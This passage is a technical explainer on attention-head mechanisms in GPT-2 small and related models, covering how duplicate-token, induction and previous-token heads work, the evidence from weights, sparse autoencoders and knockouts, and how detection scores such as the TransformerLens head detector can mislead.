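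The rest of the layer corrects for this. Most first-layer heads attend only to about the last 30 tokens, so their position signal follows the current position. Together with the position embedding that reaches the neuron directly, they contribute an upward slope that roughly cancels the downward one. After the first 200 tokens or so, the combined contribution of position for a token without an earlier copy is nearly flat, at about −0.2. A repeated token gets an extra

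$$\sum_{j \in J} a_{ij} \big( P(j) - P(i) \big) \approx s \sum_{j \in J} a_{ij}\, (i - j),$$

where $s$ is the steepness of the downward line and scale factors are left out. The sum on the right is the average distance back to the copies, counting the current token as a copy at distance zero. An average distance of 100 tokens adds about 1.0 to the neuron's input. For the token at positions 200 and 500, the average distance is 150, so the addition would be about 1.5. A word that last occurred 10 tokens ago has an average distance of 5 and gains only 0.05, which does not even make up for the −0.2.

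The first layer of GPT-2 small can produce something like a flag for repeated tokens, but it needs an MLP neuron, number 1168, to do so, and the signal grows with the distance between the copies. The neuron is therefore useless for the IOI sentence about Mary and John, where the two "John"s are six tokens apart. It tends to stay inactive throughout the first 100 tokens of a text, because the other position terms keep its input low.

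The texts that activate the neuron most strongly only partly fit this account. The neuron responds to words that recur occasionally, such as a key term that appears once a paragraph, but not to very common words. If head 0.5 attends evenly to all copies, the formula predicts a strong response to common words too, because a word that occurs every 10 tokens up to position 500 has an average distance of about 250 from its earlier copies. The token embedding, which the calculation leaves out, may suppress the response, or head 0.5 may favour recent copies, which are close by when a word is common.

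The calculation also treats the layer normalisation before the MLP as a constant factor, which is reasonable because the factor stays near 1.2 in practice. It assumes that the heads with short-range attention attend only to the current position, and that head 0.11, which attends to the whole text, does so evenly. More importantly, no one has tested whether later layers use neuron 1168, so it may have no effect on the model's predictions.

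The neuron also shows how knocking out heads can mislead. Suppose a researcher replaces each first-layer head's output with its average at the same position over other texts. The heads that cancel the slope would seem to do nothing, because their contribution depends on the current position and the average preserves it. Only head 0.5, and perhaps head 0.1, would appear to matter, although the neuron could not detect repeats without the heads that cancel the slope.

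Head 0.1 should write a different position signal because its attention decays with distance, which keeps the average position of the copies close to the current one. It may encode the distance to nearby copies more precisely, which would suit short sentences better, but this observation is still preliminary.

### Does head 3.0 write a flag?

The derivation does not apply to head 3.0, because by layer 3 the residual stream at the first "John" contains whatever the earlier layers wrote there. Head 3.0 can copy any of it, so its output could include much more than the token's identity and position.

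*Weights Read and Write Features* gives the most detailed account of this output. It splits each of the 72 attention and MLP weight matrices of GPT-2 small into 6,144 components and approximates the output of a matrix as

$$\hat{y} = \sum_c g_c\, (v_c \cdot x)\, u_c.$$

Each component measures how far the input $x$ points along one direction, $v_c$, and writes that amount of another direction, $u_c$. The gate $g_c$ is 0 when the component is not relevant, which switches it off, and 1 otherwise. On average, about 32 components of a matrix are active at each token. Each label gives a component's number and its matrix, so 224O is component 224 of the attention layer's output matrix and 1178V is component 1178 of its value matrix.

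According to the paper, component 224O writes the duplicate-token signal of head 3.0. It is active on repeated names and other repeated tokens. In tests on artificial sequences, it had the highest score for repeated tokens and the second highest for repeated names. At the second "John", its second-largest contributor is 1178V, a component that responds mainly to "John". This suggests that the head reads a particular name at the earlier position and writes a general repetition signal at the current one.

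The signal also seems to reach the S-inhibition heads. Among head 3.0's components, 224O contributes the third most to component 2861V of head 8.6 and the fourth most to 101V. Both 2861V and 101V respond to names and pronouns, and respond more strongly when the name or pronoun is repeated.

Most of this rests on calculation rather than intervention. The paper computes the link from 1178V to 224O by multiplying the attention weight, the activity of 1178V, and the overlap between what 1178V writes and what 224O reads. It estimates how much 224O matters to the final answer from a gradient, which measures how the logit difference would respond to a very small change in 224O's strength. By that estimate, 224O is among the five most important components in its matrix. But the paper does not report testing whether deleting 224O makes the model worse at picking the right name.

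The paper does delete other components. The deletion that weakened head 3.0's attention to the first "John" is evidence about where the head attends, not what it writes. Removing 14Q and 101K from head 8.6 greatly reduced its attention to the second "John". The paper describes 101K as taking input from 224O, but the contributions it reports go to the value components 2861V and 101V, so this deletion does not test whether head 8.6 depends on 224O.

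A further doubt is that the gate of 224O might open on repeated tokens because of what earlier components wrote, even if head 3.0 itself wrote nothing specific to repeats. The gate depends on the residual stream after the whole attention layer has written to it, and that stream also contains the output of heads 0.1, 0.5 and 0.10, and of the MLPs that have processed it. The paper's tests partly guard against this by considering only components that draw at least a quarter of their reading direction, measured by squared length, from the head in question, but up to three quarters could still come from other heads in the layer.

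All the detailed tracing also uses one sentence, with the names "Mary" and "John". The paper did not trace the same components through a sentence with three different names, which would have shown what head 3.0 writes when nothing repeats.

Still, this head could plausibly write a flag for repetition. Suppose its OV matrix maps "John", "Anna" and most other names partly onto one common direction. The head would then write that direction whenever it attended to an earlier name. This would signal repetition only if, when there was no earlier copy, the head attended instead to a position whose value contains little of that direction. Balogh's measurements fit the attention requirement, since head 3.0 attended far more to a true copy than to a random earlier position. The values at the positions it attends to instead would have to be measured separately.

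### Evidence from sparse autoencoders

Another method starts from the outputs of the attention layers instead of the weights. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained a sparse autoencoder for each layer of GPT-2 small. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild an activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. They trained each autoencoder on the concatenated outputs of the layer's twelve heads, before the output matrix is applied. Each feature therefore has a separate part for each head, and the size of that part indicates how strongly the head writes the feature.

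In layer 3, the researchers found many features that activate on repeated tokens. They traced each activation back to the positions the heads had drawn it from. The largest contribution came from the earlier copy of the token, whereas in an induction feature it comes from the token after that copy. Head 3.0 stood out as a source, and of the ten features most closely tied to it, the researchers judged eight to be duplicate-token features. One example is feature 342, which an earlier report, *Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024), had shown.

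This agrees with the claim that head 3.0 signals repetition, and the method does not share the gates of the parameter decomposition. But people labeled the features by looking at the texts that activate each one most, and *Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small* acknowledges that the researchers already knew which kinds of feature to expect, which made those kinds easier to spot. Head 3.0 probably writes several signals that vary with the token or its context, because one feature should be enough to describe a single universal flag and the method found more than one.

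The first-layer results fit the derivation better for head 0.1 than for head 0.5. The six features most closely tied to head 0.1 are all variants of a feature for the word "of", as expected if the head mostly writes the identity of the current token. For head 0.5, Kissane and colleagues labelled nine of the top ten features as duplicate-token features. This seems to contradict the formula, in which the token part of the output is the same with or without a repeat. But these may be features for particular words. Such a feature would also draw on earlier copies of its word whenever there were any, so a person looking at examples with repeats could easily mistake it for a repeat detector. Checking whether these features stay inactive at a word's first occurrence would settle the matter.

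The first-layer features also seem to leave something out. On ordinary text, the autoencoder for that layer preserves 99% of what the attention output contributes to the model's predictions, using only about three features per token. But when Kissane and colleagues replaced the attention output with the autoencoder's reconstruction on IOI sentences, the logit difference fell noticeably. The missing information might be the positions of earlier copies, but they did not identify it.

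#### A repeat that followed "and"

The most specific evidence about layer 3 comes from an experiment in which Kissane and colleagues set the layer's features to zero one at a time at the second mention of the repeated name in IOI sentences. Feature 7803 mattered most to the model's preference for the right name. Unlike the estimate for 224O, this experiment intervenes directly on what the layer writes, but it does not separate head 3.0 from the layer's other heads.

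The feature activates on repeated tokens whose earlier copy stood next to "and" or "or". According to the paper's text, the conjunction came after the earlier copy, but according to the caption to its examples, it almost always came before. The examples support the caption. They include "Flores" after an earlier "and Flores", and "Mandarin" after "and Mandarin". They also seem to include near-copies, such as "extension" after "and extensions".

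Because attention is causal, the first "Flores" cannot attend to later words, so its stream has no information about an "and" that follows it. A head that copies from the first "Flores" can therefore write that the name came after "and", but not that it came before. Head 2.2, a previous-token head in the layer below, could have added the information about a preceding "and" to the stream.

In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", this feature would mark the second "John" as a repeat of the name after "and". That distinguishes the two names by order without giving an absolute position or a distance. If the sentence begins "When John and Mary", a duplicate-token head cannot copy from the first "John" the fact that it comes before "and". An induction head can pick up this information because it attends to the next token, which is "and".

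Kissane and colleagues tested this kind of position signal in layers 5 and 6, where the induction heads are. They replaced the attention output at the second mention of the repeated name with the output from a different sentence. That sentence had other names and more text at the beginning and between the two mentions, but the repeated name was on the same side of "and". The model kept 93% of its logit difference, measured against setting the output to zero. When they changed only "and" to "alongside", it kept 43%. Other substitutes ranged from 29% for "including" to 68% for "plus".

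An exact position or distance can therefore contribute little to what these two layers write. The test does not cover head 3.0, but feature 7803 suggests that layer 3 encodes position in a similar form. Wang and colleagues describe duplicate-token heads as copying a position, which may be no more specific than "the name after 'and'".

### When position never reaches the values

Rotary encoding rotates only the queries and keys. In the first layer of a rotary model, all copies of a token therefore have identical values. If the head attends only to copies, including the current token, its output is

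$$o_i = \sum_{j \in J} a_{ij}\, c(e)\, e\, W_{OV} = c(e)\, e\, W_{OV}.$$

This vector is the same whether or not the token has occurred before. The table compares the two kinds of model for the earlier example. Each entry is the vector that the head multiplies by $W_{OV}$, without the factor $c(e)$.

| Token | Position embeddings in the stream | Rotary encoding |
|---|---|---|
| At 500, with an earlier copy at 200 | $e + \tfrac{1}{2}(p_{200} + p_{500})$ | $e$ |
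| At 500, no earlier copy | $e + p_{500}$ | $e$ |
| At 350, no earlier copy | $e + p_{350}$ | $e$ |

A first-layer head in a rotary model can therefore find the earlier copy perfectly and still add no information about it, so no MLP neuron could detect the repeat from the head's output.

The head can signal a repeat only if its attention goes elsewhere when there is no earlier copy. In the invented example of 50 visible positions, a head with a full self-match puts 0.94 of its attention on matching tokens when there is one earlier copy and 0.89 when there is none, so its output hardly changes. With the lowered self-match, the figures are 0.90 and 0.29, so the head writes the token's identity about three times as strongly for a repeated token as for a new one. In this case the strengthened embedding carries information about repetition, unlike in heads 0.1 and 0.5.

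This signal points in a different direction for every token. To write one common flag, the OV matrix would have to map all ordinary tokens onto a shared direction. When there is no earlier copy, the head would also have to attend to a default position, such as the start of the text, whose value lacks that direction. If it attended to unrelated words instead, they would contribute the same flag as a true copy, and the flag would no longer distinguish repeated tokens from new ones.

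A duplicate-token head in a later layer can also use information that earlier layers have added to the residual stream. One example is a two-layer model without MLPs, of the kind Olsson and colleagues analysed, in which position enters only the queries and keys. A previous-token head in the first layer copies information about each token's predecessor into that token's stream. A duplicate-token head in the second layer can then write which token came before the earlier copy. In "and John … John", it could mark the second "John" as a repeat of the one after "and", much as feature 7803 does, without any position embedding in the stream.

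Position can also enter the residual stream indirectly. If a first-layer head attends evenly to everything up to the current token, the start marker gets a quarter of its attention at position 3 and a tenth at position 9. The amount of the marker's value in the head's output therefore indicates how far into the text the token is. A duplicate-token head in a later layer could copy that information from the earlier occurrence. The signal is clear only near the beginning, since the marker's share falls to about 0.5% by position 200 and 0.2% by position 500.

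These limits follow from the formulas, and trained rotary models may use any of the routes or none. One could check this in the four heads that Balogh found in Pythia-160M, since he measured where they attend but not what they write.

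## How does it differ from an induction head and a previous-token head?

A duplicate-token head compares the current token with each earlier token, so it attends to earlier copies of the current token. An induction head compares the current token with the token *before* each earlier position, so it attends to the position right after an earlier copy. This requires each position to store which token came before it, and in the usual circuit a previous-token head writes that information.

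### The usual induction circuit

Suppose "Dursley" ("D", "urs", "ley") has occurred once in a text, and the current token is a second "D".

1. At the first "urs", a previous-token head attends to the "D" before it. It finds "D" by position and would attend to any token in that place.
2. The previous-token head writes the identity of "D" into the residual stream of "urs".
3. At the second "D", an induction head in a later layer forms its query from the current token and compares it with these records. The match is at "urs".
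4. The induction head attends to "urs" and copies it to the current position in a form that raises the logit of "urs".

*Birth of a Transformer* (2023) describes step 2 as a remapping. The previous-token head writes "D" along different directions from those that encode a token's own identity. Without this separation, later heads could not distinguish a "D" from a token that follows a "D".

Leaving out positions, normalisation and MLPs, the stream at position $k$ after step 2 is $e_k + e_{k-1} W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}$. A later head whose query comes from the current token's embedding $e_i$ then has the score

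$$s_{ik} = \underbrace{e_i W_{QK}\, e_k^{\top}}_{\text{same-token}} + \underbrace{e_i W_{QK} \big(e_{k-1} W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\big)^{\top}}_{\text{previous-token}}.$$

Duplicate-token heads rely on the same-token term. An induction head relies on the previous-token term, and its same-token term must stay small, or the head would attend to the first "D" as well as to "urs". Olsson and colleagues note that the attended token's own identity has little effect on an induction head's attention, though it strongly affects what the head then copies.

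Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, found this structure in the weights of a small trained two-layer model with one head per layer and no MLPs. The first layer's attention scores depended almost entirely on position, and each position attended to the one before it. The second layer gave high scores to positions where the first layer had retrieved a token matching the current one.

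### Target, layers, dependence and effect

| | Duplicate-token head | Induction head | Previous-token head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target from the second "D" | The first "D" | The first "urs" | The token just before |
| Fewest layers needed | One | Two | One |
| Needs a previous-token head | No | Yes, in the usual circuit | – |
| Main use of its output | Input to later heads | Raises the logit of "urs"; input to later heads | Keys of induction heads |

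Induction needs two layers because a first-layer key depends only on its token and position. The content of the key for "urs" is the same whatever token came before it, so no query can single out the "urs" that followed "D". *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling* (2024) cites a formal proof by Sanford and colleagues that a single attention layer cannot implement induction.

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) divides the induction circuit into five computations: (1) attending to the previous token, (2) copying it, (3) routing the right information into the later head's queries, keys and values, (4) matching, and (5) copying the answer to the output. A first-layer duplicate-token head doesn't need the first two, and it needs little routing because the residual stream contains only embeddings at that point.

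A small change to the architecture removes the need for the extra layer. Olsson and colleagues trained models that mix each key with the one before it:

$$k'_j = w\, k_j + (1-w)\, k_{j-1}.$$

$w$ is a learned number between 0 and 1. Suppose the query at the second "D" scores $m$ against the original key of a "D" and 0 against every other key. After mixing, the first "D" scores $wm$ and "urs" scores $(1-w)m$. At $w = 1$ the head has the attention pattern of a duplicate-token head. At $w = 0$ it has the pattern of an induction head, using a single layer and no previous-token head. In the experiment, the change shifted when induction heads formed during training.

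The same formula shows that an induction head avoids the self-match problem. At $w = 0$, the key at the second "D" comes from the preceding token, so the current token matches only if that token is also "D".

The two heads also differ in how they can help predict the next token. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on repeated random tokens and found that induction heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the twenty heads that contributed most to predicting the next token. If a duplicate-token head copied its target to the output as an induction head does, it would promote a third "D" right after the second, which is rarely a good prediction. Its output is more useful to later heads than as a direct prediction. Induction heads can also supply information to later heads, and in the IOI task both kinds feed the S-inhibition heads.

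### Knocking out the previous-token heads

Under the score formula, knocking out the previous-token heads should stop the previous-token term from depending on which token came before. "urs" would then score no better than its neighbours, so the induction head would no longer single it out. The same-token term would not change.

A duplicate-token head in the first layer should therefore be unaffected, since it gets no input from earlier heads. One in a later layer should still find the token's earlier occurrence, but might write something different. For example, head 3.0 may copy the information that a name came after "and", which plausibly comes from previous-token head 2.2.

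Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, tested the induction half of this prediction in three models, each with about a billion active parameters. Each of the 2,000 test sequences had 256 tokens, including a random pair [A][B] and later a second [A], and the model had to give [B] as its top prediction. Xu zeroed the outputs of the strongest previous-token heads and, as a control, those of randomly chosen heads.

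| Model | Previous-token heads removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 8 | 4.05% | 0.00% | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B | 9 | 1.00% | 0.00% | 2.20% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 8 | 4.80% | 0.30% | 1.30% |

Accuracy falls to almost zero in all three models, as predicted, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. An accuracy of 1% is only 20 correct answers. In OLMoE, removing random heads also caused most of the drop. In OLMo and OLMoE, some of the removed heads also counted as induction heads, so removing them directly disabled part of the induction circuit.

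The control may also be flawed, because its figures are identical to those Xu reports for a separate experiment that removed only the three or four strongest induction heads. If Xu reused those figures, the control removed too few heads, and perhaps from the wrong layers. Pythia 1B gives the cleanest result, because none of the heads removed from it was also in the induction set.

On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues measured a logit difference of about 3.1 with every head outside their circuit knocked out. Also knocking out previous-token heads 2.2 and 4.11 reduced it to 1.31, while knocking out the four induction heads instead reduced it to 0.97. The two effects are similar in size, as one would expect if the previous-token heads act mainly through the induction heads.

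Neither experiment's results show where duplicate-token heads attend after the knockout. In GPT-2 small, head 4.11 runs after heads 0.1 and 3.0, so it cannot affect them. Head 2.2 runs after 0.1 but before 3.0, so it could affect only 3.0. Measuring the attention of 3.0 with 2.2 knocked out would be a simple way to test whether it does.

### Pointer arithmetic

Induction can also work with a duplicate-token head in place of the previous-token head. The duplicate-token head at the second "D" attends to the first "D" and copies its position into the residual stream at the second "D". A later induction head uses that position in its query, shifts it forward by one, and attends to "urs". This is Q-composition, whereas the usual circuit relies on K-composition.

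*Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Ji-An, Benna and colleagues, 2024) describes both routes to induction. In the usual circuit, the earlier head matches positions and the later head matches tokens, while pointer arithmetic reverses this order.

Let the first "D" be at position $j$. If the duplicate-token head writes $p_j W_{OV}^{\text{dup}}$, the position part of the later head's score for position $k$ is

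$$p_j\, W_{OV}^{\text{dup}}\, W_{QK}\, p_k^{\top}.$$

This score has to peak at $k = j + 1$. Suppose that a single matrix $R$ maps each position embedding to the next, so that $p_j R = p_{j+1}$. If the position embeddings were evenly spaced around a circle, $R$ would be a rotation by one position. When $W_{OV}^{\text{dup}} W_{QK}$ is close to $R$, the score is close to $p_{j+1} p_k^{\top}$, which is highest at $k = j + 1$ as long as all the embeddings have the same length.

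First-layer heads such as 0.1 and 0.5 complicate this, because they seem to divide their attention about evenly between the earlier copy and the current token at position $i$. Their output then contains $\tfrac{1}{2}p_j + \tfrac{1}{2}p_i$, and the later head's score becomes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, p_{j+1} p_k^{\top} + \tfrac{1}{2}\, p_{i+1} p_k^{\top}.$$

The unwanted peak is at $i + 1$, which the head cannot attend to because attention is causal. But if neighbouring position embeddings are similar, the current token at $i$ will score almost as highly as "urs". Pointer arithmetic therefore needs either embeddings that separate neighbouring positions sharply or a duplicate-token head that gives less weight to the current token's match with itself.

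Olsson and colleagues say they have seen evidence of this mechanism in GPT-2. They describe it in one short passage, without naming any heads or giving measurements. Their own models could not use it because those models do not add position information to the residual stream. A rotary model could not use it either, unless its early layers rebuilt position information in the stream.

A model that can use pointer arithmetic may not learn it. Muşat and colleagues also analysed a simplified two-layer model in which, under certain assumptions, training can change only 19 parameters. One parameter makes the first layer match equal tokens, as a duplicate-token head does, and another makes the second layer compare a retrieved position with the shifted position of each label. These two would implement pointer arithmetic when combined with the parameter for copying the answer. Training instead produced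 the usual circuit, with only three of the 19 parameters growing large. The model had one head per layer and was trained on a single artificial task, so a larger model might still learn both routes.

### Does GPT-2 small use pointer arithmetic?

Wang and colleagues tested this route by patching the induction heads' queries, and found no significant effect. The replacement sentences gave a duplicate-token head no earlier copy to point to, so the patch should have removed any pointer. When they patched paths into the *keys* at the token after the first "John", they found the previous-token heads 2.2 and 4.11.

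This is good evidence that no single head's pointer has much influence on how these induction heads contribute to the IOI answer, but it doesn't rule out pointer arithmetic in GPT-2 small.

One reason is that a pointer could act as a backup. Suppose an induction head can see 20 tokens, the usual key match gives the right one a score of 6, a pointer adds 3, and every other token scores 0. The right token gets

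$$\frac{e^9}{e^9 + 19} \approx 0.998$$

of the attention. Without the pointer it still gets 0.955, so patching the queries would show almost no effect. With the pointer alone it would get 0.51, which is still far more than any other token. In this invented case, the pointer could do much of the job by itself, yet a test that leaves the keys intact would miss it. Patching one head at a time could also miss a pointer that several duplicate-token heads supply together.

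The test also covered only the induction heads in the IOI circuit. Ji-An and colleagues found that head 5.1, which is not in that circuit, has the strongest induction pattern in GPT-2 small on repeated random tokens. Head 5.1 could use pointer arithmetic even if 5.5 and 6.9 do not. Olsson and colleagues wrote only "GPT-2", so they may have seen the mechanism in a larger version.

The attention pattern alone cannot show which mechanism a head uses, since both mechanisms lead it to attend to the same token. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) calls heads identified by their attention "behavioural" induction heads, and notes that confirming a true induction head requires checking its mechanism.

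Even a clear effect through the queries would not establish pointer arithmetic. In a two-layer model without MLPs, researchers restricted the induction heads' queries to the token embeddings, which kept only 51% of the heads' benefit to the model's predictions. Three of that model's first-layer heads attend at least partly to copies of the current token. The researchers then let the queries also use what the first layer writes about the last three tokens, while treating those three heads as if they attended only to the current token. This restored 97% of the benefit, so the queries depended on the first layer but hardly at all on where the earlier copy was. The first-layer heads could not have copied a position directly in any case, because the model does not put position information into its values.

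A more decisive test in GPT-2 small would knock out the previous-token heads, then remove only the position part of the output from all the duplicate-token heads at once and measure the induction heads' attention.

### Heads that look similar

All three attention patterns coincide in a text such as "ha ha ha", where the second "ha" is the token before the third, an earlier copy of it, and the token that followed another earlier copy, the first "ha". Ordinary text contains many less obvious overlaps, and several other kinds of head can resemble duplicate-token heads.

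Copy-suppression heads attend to earlier instances of the token that the model is about to predict, whatever the current token is. In "All's fair in love and", earlier layers of GPT-2 small predict a second "love". At "and", head 10.7 attends to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. According to *Copy Suppression*, this behaviour accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect on ordinary web text. For 84.70% of the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten whose logits it lowers most.

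A copy-suppression head can be mistaken for an induction head on [A][B] ... [A]. If the model already predicts [B], the head attends to the earlier [B], as an induction head would, but makes [B] less likely. Olsson and colleagues called heads with this effect anti-induction heads. A copy-suppression head attends like a duplicate-token head only when the model predicts that the current token will repeat immediately, as in "ha ha ha".

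The weights can also mislead, because GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to compute logits. A head that matches a *predicted* token with its earlier copy might just be matching similar vectors. *Copy Suppression* tested this by replacing the query for a predicted token with the vector that represents a current token after the first MLP. Tokens then matched themselves much less reliably, which suggests that head 10.7 is not an ordinary same-token matcher.

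Heads that attend to the current token are harder to separate from duplicate-token heads, because a duplicate-token head that also matches the current token to itself will attend there when the token has no earlier copy. Xu classified the 30 highest-ranked heads in each of three smaller models by where they attended most strongly. Xu checked for both types but labeled 9 to 14 heads per model as current-token heads and none as duplicate-token heads. One of the models was Pythia-160M, where Balogh found four heads that respond strongly to repeated tokens. They may have ranked below the top 30. But each head got only one label, so a small difference could decide the class of a head that divides its attention about evenly between the current token and an earlier copy.

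Induction heads can look a little like duplicate-token heads. Ji-An and colleagues averaged attention scores by distance from the earlier copy of a token. They found that induction heads give higher scores to all the tokens near the copy than to more distant ones, especially those after it. A duplicate-token head had a similar curve, but it peaked at the copy itself.

When nothing matches, an induction head often attends by default to the first token of the text. In the first half of a repeated random sequence, head 5.1 attends mostly to the start marker, and in the second half it switches to the token after the current token's earlier copy. A duplicate-token head with a lowered self-match could also default to the start marker, so the two types of head may look the same on text without repeats.

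Even a test with repeated tokens can mislabel an induction head. Xu classified head 11.14 in Pythia 410M as a first-token head because it attended to the first token at 287 times the uniform rate and to the induction target at 124 times that rate. Yet removing this head alone halved the model's accuracy on the induction test.

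## How are the three kinds of head measured, and when do the scores mislead?

Researchers usually test all three kinds of head on the same text, which consists of $n$ random tokens followed by an exact copy of them. Every token in the second half has an earlier copy $n$ places back, so researchers only need to run the model and average each head's attention at each of three fixed distances.

### Three scores from one text

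With positions numbered from 1 to $2n$, and $a_{ij}$ again for the attention from position $i$ to position $j$, the scores are

$$\text{duplicate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=n+1}^{2n} a_{i,\,i-n}, \qquad \text{induction} = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=n+1}^{2n-1} a_{i,\,i-n+1}, \qquad \text{previous-token} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=n+1}^{2n} a_{i,\,i-1}.$$

The induction formula comes from *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026). It leaves out the last token, whose target is the start of the second copy rather than a token in the first. Papers differ in such details. Wang and colleagues, for instance, average the previous-token score over the whole text, including the first half.

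In A B C A B C, where $n = 3$, the targets are as follows, with positions in brackets.

| Current token | Duplicate target | Induction target | Previous-token target |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (4) | A (1) | B (2) | C (3) |
| B (5) | B (2) | C (3) | A (4) |
| C (6) | C (3) | A (4) | B (5) |

When a block of $n$ tokens repeats, the duplicate-token, induction and previous-token targets lie $n$, $n-1$ and 1 places back, so in A B C A B C they lie 3, 2 and 1 places back. In A B A B, where $n = 2$, the induction and previous-token targets coincide, so a head that always attends one place back gets a perfect induction score. In A A, where $n = 1$, the duplicate-token and previous-token targets coincide, and the induction target is the current token itself. Repeating a long random sequence keeps the previous-token target far from the other two. But the duplicate-token and induction targets are always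 adjacent, so a head that attends loosely around the earlier copy gets some credit on both scores.

The scores don't share a common ceiling. A perfect induction head or previous-token head scores 1, but a duplicate-token head that matches the current token as strongly as the earlier copy can't score above 0.5. A score of 0.45 would be nearly the maximum for such a head and unremarkable for an induction head. (At $n = 100$, a head that spread its attention evenly over everything it can see would score about 0.007.)

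*duplicate token neurons in the first layer of gpt 2* uses a looser criterion. It counts a head as a duplicate-token head if almost all of the head's attention goes to tokens identical to the current one. These presumably include the current token itself, which would remove the ceiling of 0.5 but also let a head qualify by attending only to the current token.

### The scores in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues ran the test on GPT-2 small with $n = 100$. They had picked out six heads by path patching on IOI sentences. On the random text, heads 3.0 and 0.1 had two of the three highest duplicate-token scores, heads 4.11 and 2.2 had the two highest previous-token scores, and heads 5.5 and 6.9 had two of the five highest induction scores. The attention patterns of these six heads therefore don't depend on names or on the sentence templates.

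*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* repeated the measurement on 128 sequences, with tokens from roughly the first 20,000 in the vocabulary, which leaves out many of the rarer ones. The top three duplicate scores were far above all the others, so on this test three is a fairly clear cutoff for a list of GPT-2 small's duplicate-token heads. The previous-token and induction scores declined gradually from head to head, so a list of induction heads has no similarly clear cutoff.

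Head 0.10, the seventh head tested in this part of the IOI circuit, did not pass the random-token test, even though it attends to earlier copies of names in ordinary web text. Wang and colleagues noticed its response to names by looking at attention patterns, without a score. A test on random tokens can miss any head that specialises in one kind of word, because random text contains few or no such words. A low duplicate score is therefore weak evidence that a head never matches identical tokens.

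The choice of $n$ also affects the result. Head 0.1's attention to a copy decays with distance, so its duplicate score must fall as $n$ grows. Suppose, as an illustration, that a head matches the current token and the earlier copy equally well, but its attention score drops by 0.01 for every token of distance. Ignoring unrelated tokens, its duplicate score would be

$$\frac{e^{-0.01n}}{1 + e^{-0.01n}},$$

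which is 0.45 at $n = 20$, 0.27 at $n = 100$ and 0.02 at $n = 400$. The same head would look like a strong duplicate-token head on the shortest text and like nothing in particular on the longest. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* uses $n = 1{,}000$, which would be a severe test for a head of this kind. (GPT-2 small couldn't take it at all, since it can read only 1,024 tokens at once.) Scores from papers that use different lengths are hard to compare, and a researcher who wants to know how far back a head can match should run several.

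### A ready-made detector

TransformerLens is an open-source library for studying the inner workings of language models. Its *transformer_lens.head_detector module* scores all three kinds of head on any text, not just repeated random tokens. The source code, printed in full in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/head_detector.py* (2026), builds a grid with one row for each current token and one column for each token it might attend to. Target cells contain 1 and the rest contain 0.

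- For previous-token heads, the 1s lie just below the diagonal.
- For duplicate-token heads, there is a 1 wherever the two tokens are equal and the attended one is earlier. The code clears the diagonal, because every token equals itself.
- For induction heads, the code moves the duplicate grid one column to the right.

The duplicate grid marks every earlier copy. That suits a head like 0.5, which spreads its attention over all of them.

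The detector then compares this grid $D$ with the head's attention $A$ on a text of $T$ tokens, using one of two measures:

$$\text{mul} = \frac{\sum_{ij} A_{ij} D_{ij}}{\sum_{ij} A_{ij}}, \qquad \text{abs} = 1 - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{ij} \lvert A_{ij} - D_{ij} \rvert.$$

The default, "mul", is the fraction of all the head's attention that falls on target cells. The documentation recommends it for quick exploration and recommends "abs" for more exact work. With the three built-in grids, however, the choice makes no difference to how the heads rank. If a row has $k$ targets and the head puts a total of $S$ on them, the targets contribute $k - S$ to the difference and the other cells contribute $1 - S$. Adding up the rows gives

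$$\text{abs} = 2 \cdot \text{mul} - \frac{K}{T},$$

where $K$ is the number of 1s in the grid, which is the same for every head. The "abs" measure only adds something when the user supplies a grid with fractions in it. A natural one to try on heads 0.1 and 0.5 would put ½ on the earlier copy and ½ on the current token, since this is how they seem to divide their attention.

The denominator of "mul" is the head's attention over the whole text, including rows that have no target, so the duplicate-token score also depends on how much of the text is repeated. In A B C A B C with a start marker in front, only three of the seven tokens have an earlier copy, so even a perfect duplicate-token head scores $3/7 \approx 0.43$. A perfect previous-token head scores $6/7 \approx 0.86$ on the same text.

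#### Excluding the first and the current token

When no earlier token matches the current one, a duplicate-token head may attend by default to the first token or the current token. Two options let the user ignore attention to these positions. The table gives the duplicate scores of three invented heads on the seven-token text.

| Where the head attends | mul, nothing excluded | mul, both excluded | abs, both excluded |
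|---|---|---|---|
| Half to the copy, half to the current token; the current token if there is no copy | 0.21 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Only to the copy; the start marker if there is no copy | 0.43 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2% to the copy, 98% to the current token; the current token if there is no copy | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.58 |

With both exclusions, "mul" gives the two genuine duplicate-token heads a perfect score, but it gives the same score to a third head that puts only 2% of its attention on the copy, because the exclusions remove the rest of that head's attention. "abs" is the better measure here. It gives the third head 0.58, barely above the 0.57 that a head would get for attending only to the current token.

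The April 2026 version of the code has two quirks that could affect published numbers. If a user supplies a list of texts and the name of a built-in grid, the code scores each text separately but doesn't pass the options on, so it always uses "mul" and excludes nothing. Under "mul", the code also zeroes the excluded cells in the stored attention, so a second measurement on the same stored run keeps the exclusion even if the user didn't ask for it.

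### High scores for the wrong reason

A head that always attended exactly 100 places back would get a perfect duplicate score at $n = 100$ without comparing any tokens, and one that always attended 99 places back would get a perfect induction score. Both scores would drop if $n$ changed. We can already rule this out for head 0.1 from its weights. For a head in a later layer, whose weights are harder to interpret, varying $n$ is the easiest check.

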